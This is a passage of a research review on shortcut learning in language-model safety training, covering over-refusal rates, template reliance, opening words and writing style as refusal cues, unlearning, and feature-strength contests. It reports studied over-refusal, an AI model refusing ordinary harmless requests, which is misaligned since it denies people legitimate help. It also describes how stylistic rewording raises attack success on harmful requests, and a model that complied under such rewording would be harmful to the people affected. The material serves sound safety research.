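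The refusal rate depended heavily on how closely the harmless data matched the harmful data. When the harmless data was built from triggers with one element dropped, the model refused 54.6% of everyday requests, almost as many as with Alpaca. So a counterexample may need to be nearly identical to a harmful request except for the harm.

### Harmless requests with the same vocabulary

*DeShortcut-Align* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct measurement of how much refusals depend on vocabulary. The researchers studied reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. For each of 150 harmful prompts, they had GPT-4o write a harmless one with the same sensitive words, for example a question about defending a computer system against an attack. After ordinary reinforcement learning, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 refused 98.7% of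 the harmful prompts and 94.7% of the harmless ones.

After training with their remedy, the figures were 98.0% and 32.7%. The same process produced both the harmless partners and the harmless training prompts, so the second figure partly reflects familiarity with GPT-4o's style. But over-refusal also fell substantially on independent test sets.

It is less certain that the model was reacting to sensitive words. To find them, Liu and colleagues mask one token w of a harmful prompt at a time and measure how much the probability of the model's refusal changes:

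sensitivity(w) = | average over refusal tokens of [ log p(token | prompt with w masked) − log p(token | prompt) ] |

They average this over three prompt formats and keep the highest-scoring tokens, up to fifteen or half the prompt, whichever is smaller. GPT-4o then has to use those tokens in the harmless partner.

A high score does not establish a shortcut. In "how do I poison my neighbour", "poison" is the word that makes the request harmful, so even a model that understood the request perfectly would be sensitive to it. Because the score uses an absolute value, it does not distinguish words whose removal makes refusal more likely from words whose removal makes it less likely. The calculation also holds the model's reasoning fixed, and that reasoning may already include the conclusion that the request is harmful. Half the tokens of a prompt usually convey its topic as well as containing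 its alarming words, so the paired test cannot separate Beyer's two proxies.

In an ablation, they repeated the SFT experiment on the 7B model with harmless prompts built from randomly chosen tokens instead of the most sensitive ones. Average over-refusal was 48.7% after ordinary SFT, 35.3% with prompts built on random tokens and 28.0% with prompts built on the most sensitive tokens. Random choice therefore achieved about two thirds of the improvement, though a random half of a harmful prompt's tokens will often include an alarming word anyway. The remaining difference is 22 responses out of 300, and each result comes from a single training run. Choosing tokens by sensitivity preserved refusals of harmful requests better, at 85.9% against 80.2%.

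### What each part of the remedy changed

The complete method, DeShortcut-Align, combines these contrastive harmless prompts with a way of reducing dependence on the chat template, the fixed text that wraps each message and marks where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Here the template also includes an instruction to reason first. Liu and colleagues tested whether the models refused harmful requests less often without the template. They measured this with the template gap, which is the refusal rate with the template minus the rate without it, averaged over three sets of harmful prompts.

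To reduce the gap, they run each harmful training example through the model a second time with attention to the template blocked, and train the model to produce the same safe response. In reinforcement learning, they do this only for responses that a judge model has rated safe.

The over-refusal rate is an average over 300 prompts, 100 each from XSTest and two similar sets, OKTest and FalseReject. A response counts as over-refusal unless it answers fully and without unwarranted warnings. GRPO, the reinforcement learning method, has the model write several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The results are for the 7B model.

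| Training | Harmful requests refused (with template) | Template gap, in points | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 46.4% | 1.2 | 1.7% |
| SFT | 90.2% | 12.8 | 48.7% |
| SFT + contrastive prompts | 85.9% | 14.4 | 28.0% |
| SFT + template masking | 91.1% | 4.8 | 48.0% |
| SFT + both | 86.1% | 3.6 | 33.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.9% | 6.5 | 74.3% |
| RL + contrastive prompts | 98.4% | 12.9 | 28.7% |
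| RL + template masking | 99.3% | 2.6 | 70.0% |
| RL + both | 97.1% | 3.6 | 31.0% |

Contrastive prompts reduce over-refusal but not the template gap, while template masking reduces the gap but barely changes over-refusal. Under reinforcement learning, contrastive prompts alone roughly doubled the gap. When Liu and colleagues trained with the complete method, the gap also rose, peaking at about 65 points before they turned on the masking, and then fell below that of ordinary training. Lamparth and colleagues found a similar effect with length penalties, where correcting one proxy made another worse.

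The SFT version also refused fewer harmful requests, with the rate falling from 90.2% to 86.1%. The contrastive prompts caused the drop, since template masking alone did not lower the rate. Most of the drop came from WildJailbreak, a set of requests that language models wrote to get around refusals, where the rate fell from 84.8% to 76.0%. The drop was larger in the other two models in the main comparison, from 95.4% to 88.6% in a 14B model and from 94.8% to 88.1% in Qwen3-4B. STAR-1, an earlier method that trains on harmful requests with reasoned responses, over-refused on 35.0% of prompts and refused 90.7% of harmful requests. It over-refused about as often as Liu and colleagues' SFT version and refused more harmful requests, but its template gap was much larger, at 15.4 points.

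We would expect a loss like this if some of the original refusals depended on vocabulary. The contrastive prompts are all harmless requests that contain sensitive words, like the balloon question, so they do not rule out a model that refuses only when a request is harmful and also contains such words. Liu and colleagues did not separately test harmful requests that sound innocent.

A more basic problem is that ordinary SFT seems to have included no harmless prompts. Its data consisted of 1,000 harmful prompts, to which the method adds 627 harmless ones. If so, a model could have fitted the SFT data equally well by refusing everything, refusing harmful requests, or refusing prompts with sensitive words. The model did not learn to refuse everything, because it still solved 90.2% of a set of hard maths problems, against 92.8% before SFT. But comparing the method with ordinary SFT mainly shows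 that some harmless prompts are better than none, which people who train models already knew.

The model still over-refused on a third of the test prompts, even though counterexamples made up 39% of the SFT data. By contrast, adding 8% more data was enough to fix BERT's failures on HANS. Perhaps harmful intent is much harder to learn than grammar, or perhaps much of the remaining over-refusal comes from training on data in which most requests called for refusal, rather than from a shortcut.

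### The chat template as a proxy

The template is an odd candidate for a shortcut because it surrounds harmless requests as well as harmful ones, so in normal use its presence does not indicate which to refuse. It correlates with refusal only in a dataset that contains nothing but harmful requests. A model that had learned to refuse whenever the template is present would also refuse maths problems, and Liu and colleagues' models did not.

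A milder version is more plausible. The model may have learned to recognise harm in the format it was trained on, with less of that training carrying over to other formats. Without the template, the 7B model refused 45% of harmful requests before safety training, 77% after SFT and 93% after reinforcement learning. SFT raised refusals by 44 points with the template and by 32 points without it, so about three quarters of the improvement carried over.

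The template gap can also be a misleading measure of success, because it shrinks if refusals with the template fall. The table gives the refusal rates for harmful requests under ordinary training and under the complete method. The rates without the template are calculated from the published results on each benchmark.

| Model and training | With template: ordinary → complete method | Without template: ordinary → complete method |
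|---|---|---|
| 7B, SFT | 90.2% → 86.1% | 77.4% → 82.5% |
| 7B, RL | 99.9% → 97.1% | 93.4% → 93.4% |
| 14B, SFT | 95.4% → 88.6% | 87.8% → 84.7% |
| 14B, RL | 99.5% → 95.0% | 87.9% → 91.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, SFT | 94.8% → 88.1% | 79.0% → 75.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, RL | 99.6% → 98.3% | 86.1% → 92.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, SFT (mean of three runs) | 85.3% → 85.2% | 61.5% → 73.3% |

Protection without the template improved in four of the seven comparisons. It did not change in the 7B model trained by reinforcement learning, so the gap shrank only because the model refused fewer harmful requests when the template was present. In two SFT comparisons, protection fell both with and without the template. Qwen3-1.7B provides the best evidence for the method because it is the only model that Liu and colleagues trained with several random seeds, and its gap halved without a tradeoff.

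Safety training may not have created the gap in every model either. Qwen3-4B already had a gap of 13.8 points before Liu and colleagues trained it. SFT raised the gap to 15.8 points, and reinforcement learning lowered it slightly, to 13.5. Qwen3-4B also refused 71% of harmful requests before this training, so its developer's safety training may have produced the initial gap, but this experiment cannot show whether it did.

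### The three claimed phases

Liu and colleagues also use training curves from ordinary reinforcement learning to propose how the shortcuts form. In the first 40 steps, reward, over-refusal and the template gap all rise, from which they infer that the model is learning to refuse in response to the template. From step 40 to step 100, the gap narrows while over-refusal keeps rising, which they read as a shift from relying on the template to relying on sensitive words. After step 100, the reward levels off near its maximum of 1 and the training signal fades. They call this phase "gradient starvation", after the mechanism by which a feature learned early leaves little error from which the model can learn other features.

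The curves are consistent with this history but do not establish it, because over-refusal would also keep rising if the model were becoming more inclined to refuse anything doubtful. To show that the model came to rely more on the words, they would need to test saved versions from several points in training, giving each one harmless prompts with and without the words, but they ran this paired test only on finished models.

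The third phase has a simpler explanation. GRPO compares the responses in a group, and the size of the update for response i depends on

advantage(i) = (reward(i) − group mean) / (group standard deviation + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. When every response earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and training stops. Liu and colleagues prove this themselves, to justify dropping prompts that the model always or never gets right. A model that recognised harm perfectly would earn the same high rewards and lose its training signal in the same way, so a fading signal does not reveal what the model learned.

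Their theoretical sketch has a similar gap. It treats the prediction as a weighted sum of intent and shortcut features, and assumes that the shortcut features hardly vary between examples. If nearly all the correct responses are refusals, an almost constant feature can produce them, leaving little error from which the model could learn about intent. But such a feature cannot distinguish one request from another. The sketch therefore explains why a model trained only on harmful requests might refuse indiscriminately, but does little to explain why it would refuse in response to particular words.

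Liu and colleagues also argue that their models have not switched to another shortcut, because the models resisted three kinds of automated attack better than ordinary models did. In the SFT version, average resistance rose from 82.7% to 91.7%. However, these attacks use only harmful requests, so a model that refused because of some unknown cue that accompanies attacks would also do well. Liu and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that models may use other superficial correlations, such as response style or dataset artefacts.

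### Refusals that give reasons

Beyer's remark was about ease, and a keyword rule is easy partly because of the response it triggers. If the right output is always the same apology, a model only has to detect when to produce it. The presence of a word is not enough to write a response that explains what is wrong with a particular request.

Nguyen and colleagues tested this by training the same three models again on matched data, with written reasoning before each safety decision.

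| | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe XSTest prompts refused, ordinary SFT | 59.6% | 36.0% | 62.4% |
| Safe XSTest prompts refused, SFT with reasoning | 42.8% | 0.8% | 24.0% |
| Harmful StrongREJECT prompts answered, ordinary SFT | 34.3% | 31.0% | 7.4% |
| Harmful StrongREJECT prompts answered, SFT with reasoning | 6.7% | 7.9% | 4.3% |

Reasoning reduced over-refusal in all three models, and in Llama and Gemma it also clearly reduced the number of harmful requests answered. Contrastive prompts usually improved one of these measures and worsened the other. On WildJailbreak, whose requests are disguised, reasoning helped little or not at all. Llama answered 47.8% of the harmful prompts after ordinary SFT and 45.3% after SFT with reasoning.

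The shortcut account's three conditions concern the proxy, the intended feature and the counterexamples, but not the form of the response. Alarming words were just as closely correlated with harm in both runs, yet Gemma over-refused on 36% of the safe prompts after one and almost never after the other. The account could explain this difference if writing out reasons makes harm easier for the model to use, which would be a change in availability. This is a guess, because nobody measured availability here. Kim and Kim's suggestion that stock refusals teach a model to attend to wording is consistent with it.

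Reasoned responses alone are not enough to prevent over-refusal. STAR-1 uses them and still over-refused on 35% of Liu and colleagues' test prompts, while Llama with reasoning refused 43% of XSTest's safe prompts. These are small open models, and commercial ones may over-refuse at different rates. Nguyen and colleagues counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, which may miss some refusals by models that have learned to explain themselves.

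## Question wording and writing style as cues for refusal

A question's first word and the answer format it requests are better tests of shortcut learning than sensitive words, because they have almost no bearing on harm. Refusals depend on both, but the evidence that the training data caused this is much stronger for format than for first words.

### Opening words in vision-language models

Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Mirage*, studied LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model that answers questions about images in text. Developers can make such models safer by supervised fine-tuning on VLGuard, a dataset that pairs harmful questions with refusals and harmless questions with answers. The fine-tuning seems to work very well, reducing the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA's rate of unsafe answers to VLGuard's harmful questions from 64% to 0.2%.

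Chen and colleagues counted the first words of the questions in VLGuard. More than 80% of the harmless questions began with "what", while "share" appeared only in harmful ones. WildGuard's training data had a similar skew between questions and commands.

To measure reliance on these words, they rewrote harmful test questions to open with the word associated with answers, and harmless ones to open with the word associated with refusals. The table shows the results for the 7B model, with one rewrite per question. NPO and RMU are two methods of machine unlearning, the remedy described below.

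| Training | Harmful questions answered (original → rewritten) | Harmful questions refused (original → rewritten) | Harmless questions refused (original → rewritten) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% → 74.4% | 5.7% → 3.6% | 0.4% → 0.4% |
| SFT on VLGuard | 0.2% → 24.7% | 99.8% → 70.1% | 4.5% → 91.8% |
| Unlearning (NPO) | 2.5% → 7.0% | 51.1% → 44.3% | 2.5% → 11.7% |
| Unlearning (RMU) | 1.3% → 5.1% | 4.8% → 5.7% | 1.3% → 7.6% |

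The over-refusal result is the clearest. Rewriting the harmless questions made no difference to the original model, but it raised the VLGuard-trained model's refusal rate on them from 4.5% to 91.8%. The trained model still refused 70% of the harmful questions when they opened with the reassuring word, so it had not learned to rely on that word alone. Of the four rules that fit the imagined refusal dataset, its behaviour is closest to "refuse if either".

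The figures for unsafe answers are less reliable. Chen and colleagues had another model judge whether each answer was relevant to the question, and they counted every relevant answer to a harmful question as unsafe. But turning a command into a question can soften it, so some of these answers may have been harmless. The original model's rate also rose by 10 points after the rewriting, although it had not been trained on VLGuard. Their main results also count an attack as successful if any of three rewrites of a question gets an unsafe answer. By that measure the SFT model answered 55% of harmful questions, but the original model's rate rose too, from 64% to 90%. Still, paraphrases that did not use the word had little effect on the SFT model, so rewording alone does not explain its failures.

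A masking test supports the same conclusion. When Chen and colleagues replaced "what" with a blank in harmful questions, the probability of refusal rose sharply, and when they blanked out "share" in harmless questions, it fell. Neither word is harmful, so this result is easier to interpret than that of the similar test in *DeShortcut-Align*. Blurring the images, adding noise or changing their colours changed the results by at most about a point, so the effect comes from the text.

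### Whether VLGuard caused the reliance

All of these tests change the question and keep the training data fixed, so they show that the finished models depend on opening words but not that the skew in VLGuard caused this. Chen and colleagues infer the cause from the match between the word counts and the direction of the effect, and from the fact that the original model did not over-refuse.

Most questions in SPA-VL, a dataset of preference pairs, begin with "what", and the preferred response to them is often a refusal. In a model trained on this data by reinforcement learning, opening a harmless question with "what" raised refusals from about 39% to 79%, whereas it lowered them after training on VLGuard. This reversal probably comes from the training data, although the two models also differ in training method.

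The word that weakened refusals in the SPA-VL model fits the account less well. Chen and colleagues chose it because it was rare in the training data, and one rewrite using it raised the share of harmful questions answered from about 12% to nearly 30%. A word that rare cannot have become a cue for answering. It seems more likely that the model learned to refuse harmful questions in familiar phrasings and that this refusal carried over imperfectly to unfamiliar ones.

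A direct test would be to balance the opening words across VLGuard's harmful and harmless questions, retrain the model and see whether the effect disappears. Chen and colleagues did not do this. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) reports a similar experiment on another kind of refusal, in which models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters learn to answer "I don't know" to questions about unfamiliar people. This depends on admitting ignorance, a different skill from recognising harm. As the researchers strengthened a misleading correlation in the training data, the models declined fewer of these questions, and larger models did no better.

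### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning aims to remove the influence of particular data or knowledge from a trained model. Chen and colleagues reasoned that a shortcut needs a label to attach to, so they dropped VLGuard's refusals and used only its harmful questions, in one method together with harmful answers. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) minimises

‖M(x) − c·v‖²

where M(x) is the model's internal representation of a harmful input x in a few early layers, v is a random vector and c sets its size. The model's representation of harmful material therefore becomes meaningless. Negative preference optimization (NPO) works like DPO with only the rejected half of each pair, lowering the probability of the harmful data relative to a frozen copy of the model. Both methods also train on harmless questions with normal answers, to preserve the model's other abilities.

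Both methods made the model much less sensitive to a question's opening words than SFT did, and they lowered its accuracy on four ordinary image-question benchmarks by less than two points.

However, the RMU model rarely refuses anything. About 90% of its responses to harmful questions were irrelevant, which keeps dangerous information from users but doesn't tell them why. This makes the over-refusal figures hard to compare, because an irrelevant response to a harmless "share" question would not count as a refusal. The harmful questions used for unlearning still open with the same words, so the model could have learned to respond to those words with irrelevant text. Chen and colleagues show an example of a sensible answer to a harmless "share" question, but they do not report how often the answers to such questions were relevant.

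*On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (2026) warns that after unlearning, a model can stop producing the target material under direct questions but retain associations that other questions or later training can bring back. In *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models*, Ding and colleagues (2026) instead improve the training data with examples that require reasoning about safety across several images. Training on this data greatly reduced unsafe answers on several safety benchmarks and slightly raised accuracy on general ones. These scores would not show whether a model relies on a question's opening words unless the benchmarks varied those words.

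### An attached image as a cue

Features unrelated to the request can also make newer commercial models refuse. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, attached a blank white image to harmless text requests that sound sensitive. Refusals rose from 12% to 63% in Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 12% to 46% in GPT-4o mini and from 11% to 34% in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but did not rise in Gemini 2.5 Flash. Refusals of clearly neutral requests barely changed in three of the four models. The image also reduced unsafe answers to harmful requests in the three affected models, by 18, 5 and 6 percentage points respectively.

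When Zhang and colleagues changed the blank image, refusals varied with its colour in one model and its size in another, although neither indicates risk. Users may attach images more often when they ask about risky subjects, which would justify some extra caution but not this sensitivity to colour or size. An open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, over-refused about as much as the commercial ones, so the effect does not require a company's external filter. In two other open models, the blank image made unsafe answers more common, by 33 and 39 points.

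Zhang and colleagues describe this as a behavioural shortcut and make no claim about its source in the training data. Without that data, nobody can tell whether images appeared alongside refusals in training or the models just respond unpredictably to an unusual input.

### Style patterns and unsafe answers

Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025), in *When Style Breaks Safety*, studied style patterns in harmful requests to language models, such as an instruction to write the answer as a list. They call the effect ASR inflation, after the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of harmful requests that get an unsafe answer:

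ASR inflation = ASR(style pattern + harmful intent) − ASR(harmful intent alone)

One study took 2,134 harmful requests from seven safety benchmarks, used GPT-4o to reduce each to a phrase containing only its harmful intent, and gave both versions to 36 models. In 32 of the models, unsafe answers were more common with the original wording. The increase was largest in the Mistral family and smallest in Gemma and Llama, where the original wording sometimes led to fewer unsafe answers. The increase was not related to a model's size or release date.

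A benchmark that mixes style with intent can therefore overstate how often a model complies with the intent alone. But in some of the extracted phrases, GPT-4o removed conditions and demands for detail along with the style, often leaving a fragment that does not clearly ask for anything. A model might give a harmless response to such a fragment simply because the request is unclear.

Xiao and colleagues tested the effect of writing style by adding six fixed styles to 50 harmful intents. All six raised the average attack success rate, by 1.5 points for lists and up to 28.7 points for Shakespearean English, although the legal-document style raised it in only 16 of the 36 models. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) measures how single words change refusal in eight models, and words for literary styles were among those that lowered refusal most.

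Their explanation is that models see many harmless requests in a given style during training and learn to associate that style with answering. Two correlations support it. Models that paid more attention to the style words than to the harmful ones tended to have higher inflation (a rank correlation of 0.46 across models). In the OLMo models, whose instruction-tuning data is public, the two-word phrases in style patterns that caused inflation also appeared more often in that data. Both findings are weak evidence of causation. Phrases are usually common in training data because they are clear ways to ask for something, and clear requests are easier to answer.

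The results for the six fixed styles also fit this explanation poorly. Instruction datasets presumably contain far more lists than Shakespearean English, yet lists had the smallest effect and Shakespearean English the largest. As with the rare opening word in SPA-VL, Shakespearean English may have worked because safety training did not cover it.

### Varying style in the fine-tuning data

Unlike Chen and colleagues, Xiao and colleagues changed the training data. They stripped 1,000 harmless instructions down to their core content and made several versions of each, including one that asks for a list, one that asks for a poem and one with no added style. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, on each version and tested each copy on harmful requests in every style. Because the tasks were the same in every version, differences between the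 resulting models come from the style of the requests and answers.

Fine-tuning on any version made the model less safe. Earlier studies also found that fine-tuning reduces safety, and the loss does not depend much on the examples. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), fine-tuning on 100 random harmless examples gave an attack success rate of 83% in one setting, and choosing the 100 examples that conflicted least with the safety training only reduced it to 54%. The effect of style is therefore any loss of safety beyond what fine-tuning causes in general.

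Unsafe answers rose sharply when the style of the harmful requests matched the style of the fine-tuning data, but the rise was much smaller when Xiao and colleagues mixed in more of the style-free examples. Whether the style instruction came at the start or end of the request made little difference. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists other proposed causes of safety loss, such as safety training that affects only the first few tokens of a response. None of these obviously predicts that the loss would be greatest when the styles match.

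They also tested whether the model was responding to particular words or to the requested format. After fine-tuning on list requests, it still gave many more unsafe answers to harmful requests that asked for a list in different words. The rise was considerably smaller when the training and test requests shared an opening word but asked for different formats, so the model had learned to respond mainly to the format. Chen and colleagues did not run a comparable test, so the vision-language models may have learned partly from the form of a question and partly from its first word.

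### SafeStyle and coverage

Every request for a list in the fine-tuning data is harmless, so the data is equally consistent with "answer harmless requests" and "answer requests for lists". To fix this, Xiao and colleagues' SafeStyle takes 50 harmful requests with refusals, rewrites them in the style of the fine-tuning data and mixes them into 10,000 ordinary examples. The table shows how the attack success rate on requests in that style changed after fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

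| Style of fine-tuning data | No safety examples | Safety examples in their original styles | SafeStyle |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | +28.0 points | −3.2 | −3.6 |
| Poem | +39.4 | +16.6 | −1.5 |
| News story | +34.2 | +4.5 | −8.2 |
| Legal document | +56.7 | +9.6 | −8.6 |
| Shakespearean English | +13.2 | −6.9 | −34.0 |
| Code | +36.0 | −1.7 | −8.4 |

Ordinary safety examples prevented most of the damage to safety, and for lists they did nearly as well as SafeStyle. Matching the style mattered most for poems, news stories and legal documents, where unsafe answers became more common without it. The gap was larger in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. After fine-tuning on legal documents, its attack success rate rose by 44.5 points with ordinary safety examples and fell by 6.4 points with SafeStyle.

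Counterexamples making up about 0.5% of the data were enough here, whereas 5% was not enough to correct the background shortcut in Waterbirds. One likely reason is that the Waterbirds network had to learn a new rule, while these models already refused most harmful requests and only had to extend those refusals to one more style.

This suggests that safety data should cover the styles a model will be fine-tuned on, and that a small amount is then enough. Similarly, in Xue and colleagues' experiments, a small set of closely matched harmless requests reduced over-refusal. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a comparable gap between tasks, with models refusing harmful requests less often when asked to locate something in an image than when asked a question about it. Fine-tuning on examples of harmful and harmless requests improved refusals in both tasks.

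Adding more list-style safety examples reduced unsafe answers further but made ordinary answers somewhat worse. Xiao and colleagues did not test whether several hundred safety examples in other styles would work as well as 50 in the matching style. On Dolly, a real instruction dataset with varied styles, SafeStyle beat ordinary safety examples by less than one point in all three models tested, probably because varied safety examples already cover varied data. The added refusals may also have made the models more likely to refuse harmless questions in the same style, but the researchers did not measure over-refusal on sensitive-sounding requests.

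## Contests between 37 text features in fine-tuned models

Every case so far began with a proxy that somebody already suspected, such as an opening word or a request for a list. Developers would rather know in advance which feature of a new dataset a model will follow. A 2026 project posted on LessWrong, using an automated research tool built at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to predict this in the simplest case, where two features go together in every training example and either one predicts the label perfectly. In the terms of the shortcut account, the features are equally predictive, so only their availability can determine which one the model learns.

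### The design

The project covers 37 yes-or-no properties of a short passage. Some concern style, such as whether the passage uses jargon, hedges, or consists mostly of questions, and several of these resemble the proxies in earlier cases. Nine are mechanical marks, such as the word "walnut" inserted once, or leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits throughout. Others concern content, such as whether the passage states something clearly false, gives harmful advice, or agrees with a user's mistaken claim.

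In the running example, the two features are language and the presence of code. The training data contain Spanish code, labelled X, and English prose, labelled Y. The prompt asks which of two categories a passage belongs to without explaining the categories, and fine-tuning trains the model to give the right letter. The model is then tested on Spanish prose and English code. If it labels Spanish prose X, it is relying on language, and if it labels it Y, it is relying on the presence of code. The fine-tuned model relied on language.

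The 37 features make 666 possible pairs, and the author could build all four kinds of passage for 663 of them. Each pair supplied two contests, for a total of 1,326, because its features can be combined in two ways. For example, the two classes can be English prose and Spanish code, or English code and Spanish prose. The main experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters.

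Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote each passage with the required value of both features, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked that the passage had them. Both classes used the same list of topics, so the topic could not reveal the label. The author matched passage lengths in the test data but not in the training data, so length could have been a third clue. However, length predicted the winner of a contest only 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

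### A rating for each feature

The result of a contest is the model's average preference for one feature over the other on the two kinds of passage that it did not see in training. For language against code, this is

D(language, code) = ½ · ( log[P(X)/P(Y)] on Spanish prose + log[P(Y)/P(X)] on English code )

where P(X) and P(Y) are the probabilities the model gives to each letter. D is positive if the model follows language and negative if it follows code. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and each additional nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. A difference of 5 nats means odds of about 150 to 1, and one of 12.7 nats means about 330,000 to 1.

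In the contest between emotional tone and lying, for example, one test passage described the human skeleton accurately but in gushing language, and the model assigned it to the "emotional" class by 10.4 nats. Another passage claimed in a flat tone that clockwork engines installed under the Atlantic in 1812 cause the tides. Every sentence in it was false, but the model assigned it to the "not emotional" class by 5.6 nats. Emotional tone beat lying by an average of 8 nats across the two passages.

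Feature strength is a number s for each feature, chosen so that for every pair

D(A, B) ≈ s(A) − s(B)

The features' strengths work like Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two ratings predicts the result of a match. Adding the same amount to every strength therefore changes none of the predictions. The author fitted the strengths to the measured results by least squares.

The ratings were tested by leaving out one pair at a time, recalculating them from the remaining pairs, and predicting the result for the omitted pair. For fine-tuned models, the predictions explained 74% of the variation in the results (R² = 0.74) and were right about the winner in 92.4% of pairs. The contests were also very consistent. When feature A beat B and B beat C, A also beat C 98.4% of the time, compared with 50% if winners were random.

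The shortcut account could previously predict much less about text, but these predictions depend on earlier contests. Each feature in a held-out pair had already competed against most of the other 36. A developer who finds a new proxy in a dataset would first have to run contests to rate it, or find something else that predicts its strength.

### What makes a feature strong

One candidate is how much a feature changes the model's internal activations before any fine-tuning, which would be a measure of availability. The author first examined this with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations without changing the model.

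For probes, there is a simple reason why one number per feature should be enough. Suppose that having feature A adds a vector u to a passage's average activation, and having feature B adds a vector v. In training, one class has both features and the other has neither, so the direction that separates them is u + v. A test passage with A but not B lies (u − v)/2 away from the midpoint between the classes. The probe's score for it is therefore

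(u + v) · (u − v)/2 = (|u|² − |v|²)/2

The feature with the longer vector wins. Each feature has a number, and the margin is the difference between the two. This is only approximately true of real activations, but the size of the change in activations predicted a feature's strength for probes well, even for odd features such as leetspeak. The ratings picked the right winner in 96.5% of pairs for probes.

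Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so the derivation doesn't cover it. The rank correlation between fine-tuning strength and the activation change averaged over the passage was only 0.63. Measuring the change at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers, raised the correlation to 0.85. Measurements of the base model can therefore predict fairly well which features fine-tuning will favour. This supports the second condition of the shortcut account, as the film-review study of GPT-2 did with a different measure.

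Mechanical marks were the main exception. Fine-tuned models relied on many of them far more than the passage-averaged activations suggested. The author could not establish why but suspects that fine-tuning can direct the model's attention to a cue that occupies only a few tokens.

### Where the safety features rank

Leetspeak and language were among the strongest features, and both affect nearly every word of a passage. Lying, harmfulness, sycophancy and the writer's mention of being an AI were among the weakest. On this evidence, a safety classifier trained on badly confounded data will usually learn something other than the safety feature.

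The result supports a pessimistic reading of safety fine-tuning, but it doesn't apply directly. Here, a passage is harmful if it gives harmful advice, while refusal training depends on whether a user's request is harmful. Harmful advice may be harder to recognise than a harmful request, because that requires working out what would happen to someone who followed it. Detecting a lie similarly requires knowing the truth, and a model with 1.7 billion parameters has learned fewer facts than a large one.

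When the author repeated the contests for the safety features with the larger Qwen3.6-27B, all of them became stronger under fine-tuning. Harmfulness gained the most and became more competitive with other features. This fits the idea that harm is an easier feature for larger models, but the author tested only one model of that size, and the safety features still ranked low overall.

The ranking was similar in other models. On a sample of 100 pairs, its rank correlation with the rankings from fine-tuning was 0.92 for Qwen3-8B, 0.87 for OLMo-2-7B, 0.86 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.82 for Qwen3-32B. The similarity across models from different developers suggests that the ranking does not come from one company's pretraining data. The largest model had the lowest correlation, though these figures have wide uncertainty.

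### From labels to refusals

Answering with a letter is very different from refusing a request, so models were also trained to behave differently on the two classes, for example by being cheerful on one and gloomy on the other. On pairs with a clear winner, the behaviour always followed the feature that had won the labelling contest. The strength of this link was scored from −1 to +1, where +1 means the behaviour always follows that feature and 0 means no relation. The score was +0.81 for SFT and +0.80 for DPO, which corresponds to following the feature about 90% of the time. A reward model trained on preferences in which quality went together with style followed the same ranking.

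For safety behaviours, the score was +0.83 for refusal, +0.60 for caution and +0.56 for disclosing information. Refusals therefore attached to the same features that won the labelling contests. This result is the project's closest connection to refusal training. The result does not show that harmfulness would lose to an alarming word, because the author ran these tests on an earlier list of 21 features and counted only pairs with a clear winner.

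SFT and DPO gave matching results in the feature contests, but DPO had a much larger effect than SFT when neutral preference pairs made OLMo 3 more sycophantic. In the sycophancy case, the signal was in the difference between two models' responses, whereas in the feature contests it was a property of the prompt, which both methods train on. The training method may therefore matter little when the proxy is in the prompt and more when it is in the responses.

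### Naming the intended feature

If the intended feature is the weaker one, a developer can name it in the prompt. For numerical density, the author instructed the model to classify the passage by how many specific numbers it uses and to ignore everything else, and compared this with a neutral prompt of the same form.

Naming a feature moved the fine-tuned model towards it in the large majority of the 1,326 combinations of pair and named feature. It also usually did so when the named feature had been losing, which is the case that matters in practice. Naming some of the strongest features moved the model away from them, which the author attributes to their having little room to gain. In the 27-billion-parameter model, naming worked quite well for all the safety features, including lying.

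The instruction hardly changed the probes' outputs, even though the probes read activations from a passage that came after it. It changed the model's answer but not its representation of the passage. The Claude 2 reward model behaved similarly when the user asked for truthful answers, so in both cases the prompt may affect whether the model uses a feature it already detects.

*Focus On This, Not That! Steering LLMs With Adaptive Feature Specification* (2024) trains a model to follow instructions about which features to use and which to ignore. In one example, someone asks who raised the technical question in an interview. A model without this training might answer that the man did, despite contrary evidence in the text, while a model with it can ignore gender and use what the people said.

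To use these methods, the developer must know the intended feature and be able to describe it, which is easier than listing every proxy. But in the feature contests, the instruction accompanied each passage, so we can't tell from the result how the model would behave without it. A useful chatbot has to refuse harmful requests even when the prompt doesn't remind it to look for harm.

### Counterexamples and the third cell

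The author also tried making the losing feature more obvious. Turning every sentence of a lying passage into an absurd lie, for example, moved fine-tuned models towards the losing feature by about 3.7 nats on average. That reversed 58% of near-ties but no clear contests, which had margins of 10 to 30 nats.

Counterexamples had a larger effect. A counterexample here is a passage of one of the two missing kinds, labelled according to the weaker feature. For both fine-tuning and probes, the effect depended on the number of counterexamples, not their share of the data.

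Gradient starvation may explain this, because a model learns little from examples it already fits well. With margins of 5 nats, a counterexample the model gets wrong has about 150 times the influence of an ordinary example it gets right, so adding ordinary examples does little to dilute it. If so, a developer who has found 100 good counterexamples would not need ten times as many for a dataset ten times as large.

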